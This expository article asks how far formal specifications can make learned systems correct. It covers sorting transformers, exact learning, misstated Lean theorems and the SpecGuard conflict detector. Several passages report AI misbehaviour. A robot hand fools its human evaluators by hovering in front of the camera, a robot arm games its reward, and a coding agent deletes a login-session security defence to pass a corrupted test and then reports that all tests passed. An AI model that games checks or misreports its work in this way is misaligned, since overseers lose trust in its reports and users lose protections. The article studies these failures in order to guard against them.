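# Do formal specifications guarantee that learned systems are correct?

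## Specifications, learned systems and three ways to connect them

A formal specification states which outputs of a system are acceptable for each input, precisely enough for a machine to check. Programmers have long used specifications to prove that software does what it should. A learned system is a fixed program, today usually a neural network, produced by training on examples. Nobody wrote its rules, and its inner workings are hard to read. People would like learned systems to come with the assurance that a specification can give for written programs, but it is not obvious how much of it carries over.

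Sorting a list of numbers is a good running example because everyone agrees on the right answer, so a trained network's mistakes can't be blamed on a vague definition of sorting. It is not a typical machine-learning task, as Bollig (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, because the data contain no hidden pattern to discover.

### The rule and the program

Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on proving programs correct, specifies sorting in two clauses. For every input list, the output must be in order and must be a permutation of the input, meaning it has the same items, each occurring the same number of times. The chapter defines empty and one-item lists as in order, and a longer list as in order if its first item is no larger than its second and everything after the first item is in order.

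Neither clause is enough alone. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies the first, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second. Together they form a complete specification, which determines whether any given answer is correct. Each alone is a partial specification, which states only some of the properties a correct answer must have. In *SortBench*, Herbold (2025) asked seven language models to sort long lists, and all of them dropped items and added new ones. A check for order alone can miss these errors.

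The program takes about ten lines. It sorts a list by setting the first item aside, sorting the rest, and then inserting the item in front of the first number that is at least as large. The proof has the same structure as the code. Inserting a number this way keeps an ordered list ordered and neither loses nor duplicates anything, so by induction the program satisfies both clauses for lists of any length. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, can confirm this without running the sort.

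### The trained sorter

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, gave the same job to small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, which start at random values. Training then repeats a loop:

1. Draw a batch of examples. Here a batch was 4,096 random lists, typically of 16 different whole numbers, each followed by its sorted version.
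2. Run the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next number at each position of the output.
3. Compute the loss, a single number for how bad the predictions were. The usual choice, cross-entropy, averages −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct next number. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal.
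4. Adjust the weights. A procedure called the optimiser works out, for each weight, which direction lowers the loss, and moves it a little that way.

After 60,000 rounds the researchers stopped. From then on the weights stay put, and what remains is a fixed function from lists to lists.

The specification entered this process only through the sorted versions made in the first step, and nothing else in the loop refers to order or permutations. The sixty thousand batches contain about 246 million lists, a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 × 10³⁸ possible lists of 16 distinct numbers between 1 and 256. The network can sort the rest correctly only if it has learned a rule that extends beyond its examples.

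### Right on average, right always

A system's average error is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on an input drawn from a stated distribution. This is usually the training distribution, which describes how likely different inputs are to occur in training. A system is exact if it is correct on every valid input, however rare, as insertion sort is. Machine-learning practitioners mostly estimate average error, by running the system on fresh inputs and counting mistakes. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out that this reveals only average-case performance, and that no amount of testing can formally guarantee a system's behaviour.

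The trained sorters show how wide the gap can be. The networks scored 100% accuracy at the training length, yet some of them cannot sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers, such as 41 to 56. Only about two in every 10²³ random lists of 16 numbers up to 256 are such runs, so no feasible random test would find one, and they add a negligible amount to the average error.

A failure like this is a systematic error, meaning that it recurs on an identifiable kind of input and does not average out. How much it matters depends on how often that kind of input occurs, which can change. If a list holds K different numbers out of N, the average gap between neighbours in sorted order is (N + 1)/(K + 1). With N = 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 4 for a list of 64. In a list of all 256, every gap is 1. Longer lists therefore contain many of the close neighbours that the faulty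 networks mishandle, so those networks fail on them. They lack length generalisation, the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in training.

Other networks, trained on the same data in the same order, had no such trouble. The examples fitted two rules, one using only the first of the transformer's two attention layers (the parts that bring in information from other positions in the list) and the other using both. Only the two-layer rule handles close neighbours correctly. A learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data is its inductive bias, and it can depend on details that look irrelevant to the task. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave both layers starting weights on the same scale, 0.01, 26 of 100 runs ended with the two-layer rule. All 100 did when they raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none did when they instead raised the first layer's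 to 0.012. The simpler rule is not always the safer one either, since it was worse for sorting but better for finding the smallest number in a list.

### Three uses of a specification

A specification can bear on a learned system during training, after training, or each time the system answers.

A specification can serve **as a source of labels or rewards**. Labels are the right answers attached to examples. For sorting, they are easy to produce by running insertion sort on random lists. A reward is a score for an answer that the network itself produced, and here the two clauses are enough to compute it. In principle, this provides an unlimited training signal that is always correct. If the network is large enough and the optimiser works well, average error on the training distribution should then become very small. The network can still make mistakes, however, as the faulty sorters did even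 though all their labels were correct. Kohli and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which training reduces a computed bound on the worst violation of the specification over a whole region of inputs, rather than just the mistakes on sampled inputs.

**As a property to prove of the finished network.** A trained network is a mathematical function, so one can state the specification as a theorem about it. Bollig does this for sorting: for all inputs x₁, …, xₘ, if the network returns y₁, …, yₘ, then the y's are in order and are a rearrangement of the x's. A proof would show that the network sorts every list of one fixed length correctly, as insertion sort does for lists of any length.

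A theorem about a network can be proved only if it is true. Bollig compares two tiny networks of identical shape. Both use ReLU, the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). The last two terms always add up to x₂, and the first adds x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, so the network returns exactly the larger number. The second network has weights like 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). A user might accept these errors, but no verification method can prove that this network computes the maximum, because it doesn't. One can instead prove a weaker property or retrain the network.

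The specification can serve as **a test applied to each answer**. The network stays unproven, but every output is checked against the specification before anyone relies on it. For sorting, one pass through the output checks the order, and comparing how often each item appears in the input and output checks the permutation. A sound check never accepts an answer that violates the specification, so every list that passes is correctly sorted, however the network produced it. The check cannot ensure that the network produces a right answer. A network that fails on close neighbours will still fail on them, and the user will get a rejection instead of a wrong list and need a fallback. Some properties also can't be tested this way. Robustness, for instance, requires that small changes to an image leave its classification unchanged, which a single answer cannot show.

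### When rare failures matter

The harm a rare error does depends on where the system is used. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about rare errors because a powerful system that fails badly may do irreversible harm, a point pressed by Paul Christiano, one of the field's theorists. Good average performance does not protect against such a failure, whether it comes from an unfamiliar input or occurs with small probability on familiar ones, because retraining the system afterward cannot undo the harm.

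Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting high-stakes if, besides the ordinary measure of performance, it has some kind of catastrophic failure that must not happen even once in deployment. They imagine people checking a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, while the deployed system produces hundreds of millions. If one output in a million is catastrophic, 30,000 checks have about a 3% chance of catching one, while 100 million outputs will contain about 100. Ordinary training usually leaves such failures in place because they don't appear among the outputs checked.

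Their experiment shows that average performance on ordinary test data can miss a real improvement in reliability. A language model continued short stories, and a second network, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character got hurt. On ordinary test data, the first version of the classifier let through 2 of 2,447 such continuations. The team then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each time finding inputs that fooled the classifier, adding them to the training data and training it again. The final version also let through 2 of 2,447. Contractors with a search tool could still find new failures, but they now needed 26 minutes on average to find one, up from 13.

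Older branches of engineering set their targets for the worst case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. When they score AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, they leave safety out of the overall average because an agent that did catastrophic harm 1% of the time and otherwise behaved safely would still score well. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged even leading agents unreliable enough to pose risks.

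Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* also covers the opposite case. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions made before retraining can take a mistake into account, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall of order ρk√T, compared with a system that always acted as intended. The average shortfall per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which shrinks towards zero as the system stays in use. When the inputs change, the system does badly until its owners retrain it on the new inputs, but the losses in the meantime stay small.

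Christiano acknowledges that mathematicians can prove bounds of this form when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), but that a neural network's loss is not. He expects something similar to hold anyway, on heuristic grounds. He also grants that low stakes per decision do not make a situation safe, because things can get worse through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

So the same sorter, with the same weights, could be good enough to order a playlist but not a waiting list for donor organs.

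### Suitability

Suitability is how well a given learner can reach the required correctness on a task with feasible data and computation. "Learner" here means the whole training method (architecture, data representation, loss and optimiser). The claim that neural networks are bad at sorting is therefore incomplete without specifying the learner and the required correctness.

Results on sorting vary widely with the learner. *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021) describes an attempt to train plain, fully connected networks to sort. The experimenters had no meaningful success beyond five numbers, and even the smallest networks that succeeded took more than 50 tries. Yet some networks can sort exactly. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) builds one by hand from exact minimum and maximum operations, following a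 sorting method designed for hardware circuits. The obstacle in the earlier experiment was finding suitable weights by training.

Transformers do better, and small changes to the method can greatly affect their accuracy. Awasthi and Gupta (2023), in *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, trained them on lists of up to 20 numbers. Accuracy was 100% at those lengths and below 1% at length 100. They then added a second exercise, naming the number that follows a given one in sorted order, and put more repeated numbers into the training lists. Accuracy at length 100 rose to 92.6%, which is good enough for the playlist but still far from exact. A counting exercise, which sounds just as relevant, produced worse results than no second exercise. In the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, giving each layer two attention heads (attention units working in parallel) instead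 of one removed the failure on long lists.

*Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (2017) describes a learner that trains on execution traces, which are step-by-step records of a sorting program running, and that can call itself on smaller versions of a problem. For sorting, it trained on 100 traces from lists of at most two numbers. Because recursion breaks every problem into the same few kinds of step, a finite set of test inputs can cover every situation the learned program will meet. If the program handles all of them correctly, that amounts to a proof that it is correct for inputs of any length. The proof requires the set of situations to be small, so it no longer works for inputs such as handwritten digits or recorded speech, for which the set could be infinite.

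## What can and cannot be formally specified

Proving that a network reads handwritten digits correctly requires a formal statement of which grids of pixels show each digit, and nobody has one. Sorting is at the other extreme, because it can be fully specified by two conditions, that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the same items as the input. Most tasks people give to learned systems fall somewhere between the two.

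### From arithmetic to recommendations

Arithmetic has complete rules for whether an answer is correct. When multiplying a and b, an answer y is correct exactly when y = a × b, however large the numbers. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues) gives the general form of such a rule as ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), which means that whenever the input x satisfies the precondition P, the input and the output y together must satisfy Q. For division, P would exclude a divisor of zero.

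For image classifiers, people can usually write down only partial properties, and the best known is robustness to small changes in the image. It requires that if μ(x₁ − x₂) < β, then f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂), where f is the network, μ measures the size of the change and β is the limit on it. A network that answers "cat" to every image satisfies this. If ≈ means "has the same label" and every grid of pixels counts as an input, only a network that gives every image the same label can satisfy it. This is because any photo of a cat can be turned into any photo of a dog through a long series of changes, each smaller than β, and the label would have to stay the same at every step. The local version of the property avoids this problem because it covers only images close to one chosen image, whose correct label a person has supplied.

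People define the task of recognising a pedestrian by examples. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a task that imitates human perception. CSET's policy brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety* calls it fairly straightforward to describe precisely which picture tiles contain a traffic light. The two claims are compatible because they concern descriptions for different readers. A person can apply the description "contains a traffic light" because they already know what one looks like, but a machine would need the description in terms of pixels.

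One way around this is to specify the larger system. For a car with automatic braking, Seshia and colleagues write G[AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ], which requires that at all times (G), if the car is moving, its distance from every obstacle exceeds Δ. This requirement is precise and is what passengers care about, but it doesn't define a pedestrian. The researchers can use it to derive which images are worth searching for dangerous mistakes, but they say that this guides the search and is not a specification of the network.

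With content recommendation, even examples run out, because people looking at the same example disagree about whether the recommendation was good.

### Specifying the task and specifying the check

In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of specification. A statement specification describes what a task should accomplish, while a solution specification describes how to verify a proposed answer. In ordinary software, the first might be a requirements document and the second a set of tests. In a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, the first is a formal statement and the second is a proof that the code satisfies it.

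Sometimes one text both states the problem and provides a way to check the answer. Their example is "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. But the equation has three solutions, −1, 0 and 1, and substituting 0 doesn't reveal that the other two are missing. If "solve" means "find all the solutions", substitution is only a partial check, as is testing that a sorted list is in order without counting its items.

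Tests usually specify only part of what a system should do. A vague statement is worse, because it leaves nothing definite to check. Stoica and colleagues imagine a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris. The user means a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the assistant gives the flight time from Italy to France. The assistant could have asked which cities the user meant, or stated its assumptions in the answer. Either would have clarified the request before anyone judged the answer.

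### Are some tasks too complex to specify?

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that recommendation, translation and email drafting are hard to specify because of complexity and disagreement.

One way to measure a specification's complexity is by the length of the shortest program that implements it, known as Kolmogorov–Solomonoff complexity. Under this definition, the program takes any other program and returns whether it meets the specification. Taken literally, that rules out even sorting, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide whether an arbitrary program sorts. The length of a program that checks individual answers is a fairer measure, and for sorting that program is a few lines long.

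Their main claim is that many tasks need specifications of more than a million lines of code. They call this a conjecture, and they neither prove it nor cite a proof. Their two examples are the European Union's AI Act, which is 144 pages long and still far from formal, and the very long standards for web languages such as HTML. These examples show that committees write long documents, but they don't rule out shorter specifications that would be adequate.

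Almost all possible rules connecting inputs to outputs have no short specification, because there are far more rules than short programs. This gives little support to the conjecture that some useful tasks have no short specification, since almost all of those rules are arbitrary tables that nobody wants a machine to follow. A theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in the 1970s limits what can be proved about a particular task. For any set of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a fixed limit such that the axioms cannot prove that any task's shortest program is longer than that limit. For the usual axioms of mathematics, the limit is far below a million lines, so nobody will prove that recommending content needs a million-line specification, even if it does.

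The conjecture is still plausible, and if it holds, it is a bigger problem for the people who must approve the specification than for machines. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes it as too long for any human to digest. Mathematicians can still rely on the proof because the hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state, and they can read those. But to approve a million-line specification, people would have to read the specification itself, which is too long.

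Disagreement is a separate limit, and it applies even to short specifications. "Recommend whatever most people watch to the end" is easy to check, but many people would reject it as a standard. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to criminal punishment, where societies never agreed on the correct sentence for every offence and instead wrote constitutions that set out who may change the law and how. They suggest doing the same for algorithms. One system they cite, WeBuildAI, lets donors, recipients, volunteers and the organising charity vote on where donated food goes. A machine can check that the votes were counted properly, but people may still disagree about whether the food went to the right place.

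### Precise and wrong

A specification can be short, formal and undisputed and still describe the wrong thing. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected about 60 examples by 2020.

In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. If both blocks have height h, that face is at height 0 when the red block stands upright on the table, and at height h when the block is either stacked on the blue one or turned upside down on the table. Stacking and flipping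 therefore earned the same reward, and the arm learned to flip the block because flipping was easier.

The training method worked correctly and found an easy way to earn the reward. (An agent can also learn a wrong goal from a correct reward, which is a different failure.) Krakovna and colleagues list what the reward left out, all of it obvious afterwards: the top face must be above the bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. They also warn that such omissions matter more as algorithms improve, because a strong learner can find a loophole that a weak one would miss.

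People can judge a system's results instead of writing a formula, but what they reward can still differ from what they want. In one example, human evaluators rewarded a simulated hand for grasping an object, and it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked to them like it was grasping the object.

### Mis-stated theorems

Mathematics has this problem too, because a proof checker rules out loopholes in the argument but not in the statement being proved. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, establishes that a proof proves a formal statement. It cannot establish that the formal statement is the intended one, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026).

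*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, contained a definition that no polynomial could satisfy. It was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + 3x + x², and it required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But Lean assigns a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficients beyond the highest power that occurs are zero, which is even. For 1 + 3x + x², the coefficients are 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Any claim that all such polynomials have some property was therefore trivially true, and any claim that one exists was false, whatever the answer to the intended question. A correction of a few characters restricted i to the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

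Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misstated problems. In 252, the error arose in translating a clear source into Lean. In 23, the source relied on a convention that experts take for granted, and in 16 the source itself was wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of test problems and their variants, about 10,000 statements in all, and found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as theorems with counterexamples or with assumptions that nothing satisfies. Dividing the defects by the statements doesn't give an error rate, because many variants repeat the same problem and the checks miss statements that are sensible but different from the original.

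The direction of the errors in formal statements matters more than their number. An error that makes a theorem too easy is harder to notice than one that makes it false, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to check the statement. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found both kinds in a popular set of competition problems. Sixteen were unprovable as stated, and others were so simplified that a system earned full credit for proving much less than the original problem. An audit of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures* gives a rough idea of the proportions. At least 14 did not match their sources, but seven of those were still valid problems of similar or greater difficulty, four were unprovable, and only three were weaker than intended.

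Erdős Problem 124, a question about writing whole numbers as sums of powers, shows that a statement can go wrong both in its formal version and in its original wording. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, which produced a complete Lean proof. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether this was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement did contain an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof settled the problem as published. However, Paul Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, as Terence Tao explains in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, and without it the problem follows from a known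 result. The harder problem that Erdős presumably had in mind stayed open.

No checker could have caught the missing hypothesis, because it was not in any text the checker had. According to Quanta Magazine, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, often has to work out which version of an ambiguous problem is sensible. Trying to formalise the problem can help. Repeated attempts to state Problem 978 in Lean led to several new conditions being added to the original wording.

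AI systems do not yet reliably detect errors in their own formal statements. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes using AI agents to build a library of statistical theory in Lean. Three false statements survived several rounds of the agents' own review. The agents repeatedly failed to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were false. In a more successful case reported in *Ax-Prover* (2025), the agent noticed that a machine-translated theorem had contradictory premises and proved the theorem's negation instead.

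### Catching a broken task before the agent starts

A programming task often comes with two specifications, an English description and a set of tests, which can contradict each other. Coding agents rarely report such contradictions. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) gives an example in which, according to the description, the agent was supposed to preserve a defence against hijacked login sessions, but a corrupted test could pass only without it. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

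Their system, SpecGuard, looks for the contradiction before any agent starts work. It uses a language model in three roles:

1. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that computes the intended behaviour.
2. The second translates the tests into Lean without judging or repairing them.
3. The third writes a connector, which feeds each test's inputs to the program from step 1 and compares the result with what the test demands.

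Lean then tries to prove that no implementation can satisfy both the generated specification and the translated tests. In one task, the description requires a date function to print years with four digits. The Lean program pads the year 1 to "0001", but the expected output in the corrupted test is "001". Lean computes both values and finds that they differ, and this mismatch serves as a certificate that anyone can recheck. If the connector cannot match a test to the specification, SpecGuard returns "inconclusive".

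Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real repair jobs from public Python projects, after altering a test in each so that it contradicted the description. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, SpecGuard detected 57.0% of the conflicts and certified 51.1%. It wrongly cleared 8.1% of the tasks and was inconclusive on the rest. The same model used as a judge, by majority of five votes, wrongly cleared 39.8%. SpecGuard's lower rate comes from abstaining, since the judge detected more of the conflicts, 60.2%. SpecGuard also raised more false alarms on the unaltered tasks, 6.0% against the judge's 2.3%. A user who held back both the flagged and the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the altered tasks and about 24% of the unaltered ones. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8%, but certified slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

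The breakdown by kind of task is more useful for judging what people can specify. The researchers sorted all 349 tasks by whether the description covers the behaviour that the altered test checks, and by what a specification would have to include to settle that behaviour. The figures are percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over three runs.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Detected | Certified | Inconclusive | Wrong verdict |
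|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the description cover the tested behaviour?** | | | | | |
| Directly | 251 | 60.3 | 55.0 | 29.7 | 10.0 |
| Only something closely related | 47 | 58.2 | 51.1 | 37.6 | 3.5 |
| Not at all | 51 | 39.9 | 32.0 | 56.9 | 3.3 |
| **What must the specification include?** | | | | | |
| A sequence of changing states | 18 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 22.2 | 5.6 |
| Only the explicit inputs | 81 | 71.6 | 63.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
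| Behaviour of the surrounding framework | 202 | 55.9 | 51.0 | 35.3 | 8.6 |
| Behaviour of outside systems | 5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| Particular stored data | 28 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 41.7 | 27.4 |
| A heavy algorithm | 15 | 28.9 | 17.8 | 68.9 | 2.2 |

Complicated algorithms mostly made SpecGuard give up, and seldom made it wrong. Tasks that depend on stored data were more dangerous, with a wrong verdict in more than a quarter of runs, because the model had to reconstruct facts that the description never mentioned. (The similar figure for outside systems rests on only five tasks.)

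In one of the 51 tasks whose descriptions don't cover the tested behaviour, the description concerns stacking matrices, while the altered test concerns multiplying them. SpecGuard rightly returned "inconclusive" there, yet it certified a conflict in 32% of runs on such tasks. The researchers count these runs as successes because the tests were corrupt. But if the description doesn't specify the behaviour, the specification that contradicted the test must have come partly from somewhere else, such as the existing code or the model's own assumptions.

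Lean proves that two formal texts conflict, but someone still has to judge whether those texts match the English description and the original tests, and this is the weak point of every certificate. An expert who reviewed 60 certificates found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one, the connector for a plotting task returned "test fails" regardless of what the test required. The conflict was real and Lean accepted the proof, but the theorem had nothing to do with the test. Of 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, 69% came from the connector, 20% from the specification and none from Lean's proof checking.

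Writing the specification is already close to routine for small self-contained problems. SpecGuard's specification was provably equivalent to the human-written one in 180 of 187 competition-style tasks. But in recent GitHub projects, it found nine of 22 genuine conflicts, wrongly cleared one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

A learned system can fail because its specification doesn't capture what people want, as with the flipped Lego block, or because the system doesn't satisfy the specification, as with the sorters that mishandled close neighbours. From here on, we assume that the specification is right.

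## What training examples leave undecided

Even a perfect specification reaches a learner only through examples, and different rules can fit them all, as the two sorting rules of Gatmiry and colleagues did. The learner's inductive bias then decides between them. (The same gap lets an agent learn a wrong goal from a correct reward.)

### Average loss and worst loss

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to a mismatch between two objectives. Let ℓ(x, θ) be 0 if a network with weights θ answers input x correctly and 1 otherwise, and let μ be the training distribution.

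| | Statistical learning | Exact learning |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | minimise L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], with x drawn from μ | minimise L*(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ), over all valid x |
| Meaning | the average error on μ | 0 if every answer is right, 1 if even one is wrong |
| Cost of a mistake on an input that comes up once in a billion | one billionth | 1 |

The computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced the term "exact learning" in 1988. The worst loss on any single input equals the worst average loss over all possible distributions of inputs, because one of those distributions contains only the input on which the network does worst. An exact system therefore works for any mix of inputs its users bring.

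For average error, the theory is very encouraging. A linear classifier multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose some unknown linear classifier produced the labels, and the learner picks any linear classifier that gets all n training examples right. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average error = O(d log(n/δ) / n).

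Up to a constant and a logarithm, doubling the number of examples halves the error. The allowance for bad luck, δ, sits inside the logarithm, so a much smaller δ costs few extra examples. The bound holds for every input distribution, and the number of possible inputs does not appear in it. (It does not carry over directly to neural networks, as György and colleagues concede, though their average error also falls steadily with more data.)

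The bound can hold even if the system is wrong on rare inputs, because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The test will probably also miss inputs that training was likely to miss. Exact correctness requires the system to be right on every input, including the rare ones.

### "Greater than" or "greater than or equal to"

A learner receives two whole numbers of m binary digits each, so its input is d = 2m bits. One rule outputs 1 if the left number is greater than or equal to the right one, and another outputs 1 only if the left number is strictly greater. Both are linear classifiers that weight each bit by its place value, positive on the left and negative on the right, so the weighted sum is the left number minus the right. The first rule outputs 1 when this sum is at least 0, and the second when it is at least 1. On random pairs, each rule outputs 1 about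 half the time, so neither label is rare.

The rules differ only on ties, which have probability 2⁻ᵐ. For 32-bit numbers, that is one pair in about 4.3 billion. If the training examples include no tie, both rules produce the same training set, so the learner must respond to both in the same way and will be wrong about at least one of them. The probability that n random pairs include no tie is (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − n2⁻ᵐ. This probability is more than one half when n is less than 2ᵐ⁻¹, or about 2.1 billion for 32-bit numbers. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules then add up to at least one half, so it fails on at least one of them with probability at least 1/4. The argument applies to any learner, including neural networks.

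The general theorem works the same way. Let H be the set of rules that might be the right one, and let p be the smallest probability that two different rules in H disagree on a random input. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, for every learner there is a rule in H that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4. This lower bound is nearly the best possible, because about log |H| times as many examples are enough.

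In this example the training distribution covers the whole input space, since every pair has the same chance of appearing. The common explanation for a network's mistakes, that the training data didn't cover some part of the input space, therefore doesn't fit here. György and colleagues also give a starker case, in which one rule always answers 0 and its rival answers 1 only for a string of d zeros. Telling them apart takes on the order of 2ᵈ random strings, or about 10³⁰ when d = 100.

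One labelled tie would settle the choice between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to", and anyone who has the specification can add one. But a flexible network can also represent a rule that is right on every pair of 32-bit numbers except one. For that rule, p is 2⁻⁶⁴, and the theorem requires about 9 × 10¹⁸ random examples.

A network that has learned the wrong rule for ties makes about two mistakes in ten billion random comparisons, which is good enough for any low-stakes use. György and colleagues accept that training on more and more benchmarks may produce systems that are coherent for all or most practical purposes, but argue that this is not enough when the stakes are high. The mistakes also become common if the inputs change. If the same network compares ages in whole years from 0 to 99, one random pair in a hundred is a tie.

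### Learners with no preference

The theorem proves only that every learner fails on *some* rule, but a developer usually needs a learner to succeed on just one. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always returns "greater than or equal to" never fails when that is the right rule.

György and colleagues close part of the loophole for symmetric learners, which have no built-in preference between certain alternatives. For example, a plain, fully connected network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike before training. If the positions are shuffled in the same way throughout the data, training produces the same rule with its inputs shuffled. With suitable starting weights in the last layer, the network also treats the two labels alike, so swapping 0 and 1 in the training labels swaps them in the predictions.

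Exchanging the left and right numbers turns "left is at least right" into "right is at least left", and swapping the labels then turns this into its opposite, "left is greater than right". A learner that has both symmetries must therefore fail equally often on the first and last of these rules. With fewer than 2ᵐ⁻¹ random examples, its failure probabilities on those two rules add up to at least 1/2, so it fails with probability at least 1/4 on "greater than or equal to".

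A transformer distinguishes positions, but with random starting weights it treats all symbols alike. Exchanging 0s and 1s throughout both numbers reverses their order, so the argument still holds if this exchange replaces the first one. The argument doesn't apply to a language model already trained on a lot of text about numbers, because it no longer treats the digits alike.

The best reply to the lower bounds is that a learner may already be biased toward the right rule, as the sorting transformers were with suitably scaled starting weights. Developers can also build a bias into the architecture, for example by making a network's answer independent of the order of its inputs. György and colleagues see a trade-off, because handling the variety of natural language requires a general learner, and general learners have many symmetries. Random examples that fit both rules also cannot show which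 one the learner has learned, so developers have to demonstrate a favourable bias some other way.

### Logic problems

The comparison example is a theorem about what could go wrong. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed a similar failure in practice, in a setting where most of the usual explanations for failure do not apply.

The problems consist of facts ("Alice is happy"), rules ("if happy and tired, then kind") and a query ("is Alice kind?"). Each problem uses between 5 and 30 adjectives, whose meanings don't affect the answer, and needs at most six steps of reasoning. Forward chaining gives the correct answer by applying every rule whose conditions hold, adding the conclusions to the facts, and repeating until nothing new appears. A program can therefore label any problem without error.

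The network was BERT, an early transformer language model. To show that it was large enough for the task, the researchers first set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps. They then trained the same architecture on examples generated in two ways. "Rule-first" sampling draws facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. "Label-first" sampling decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the space, and each supplied 560,000 problems for training and testing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of reasoning steps. Guessing would score about 50.

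| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
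| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-first, slightly changed | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

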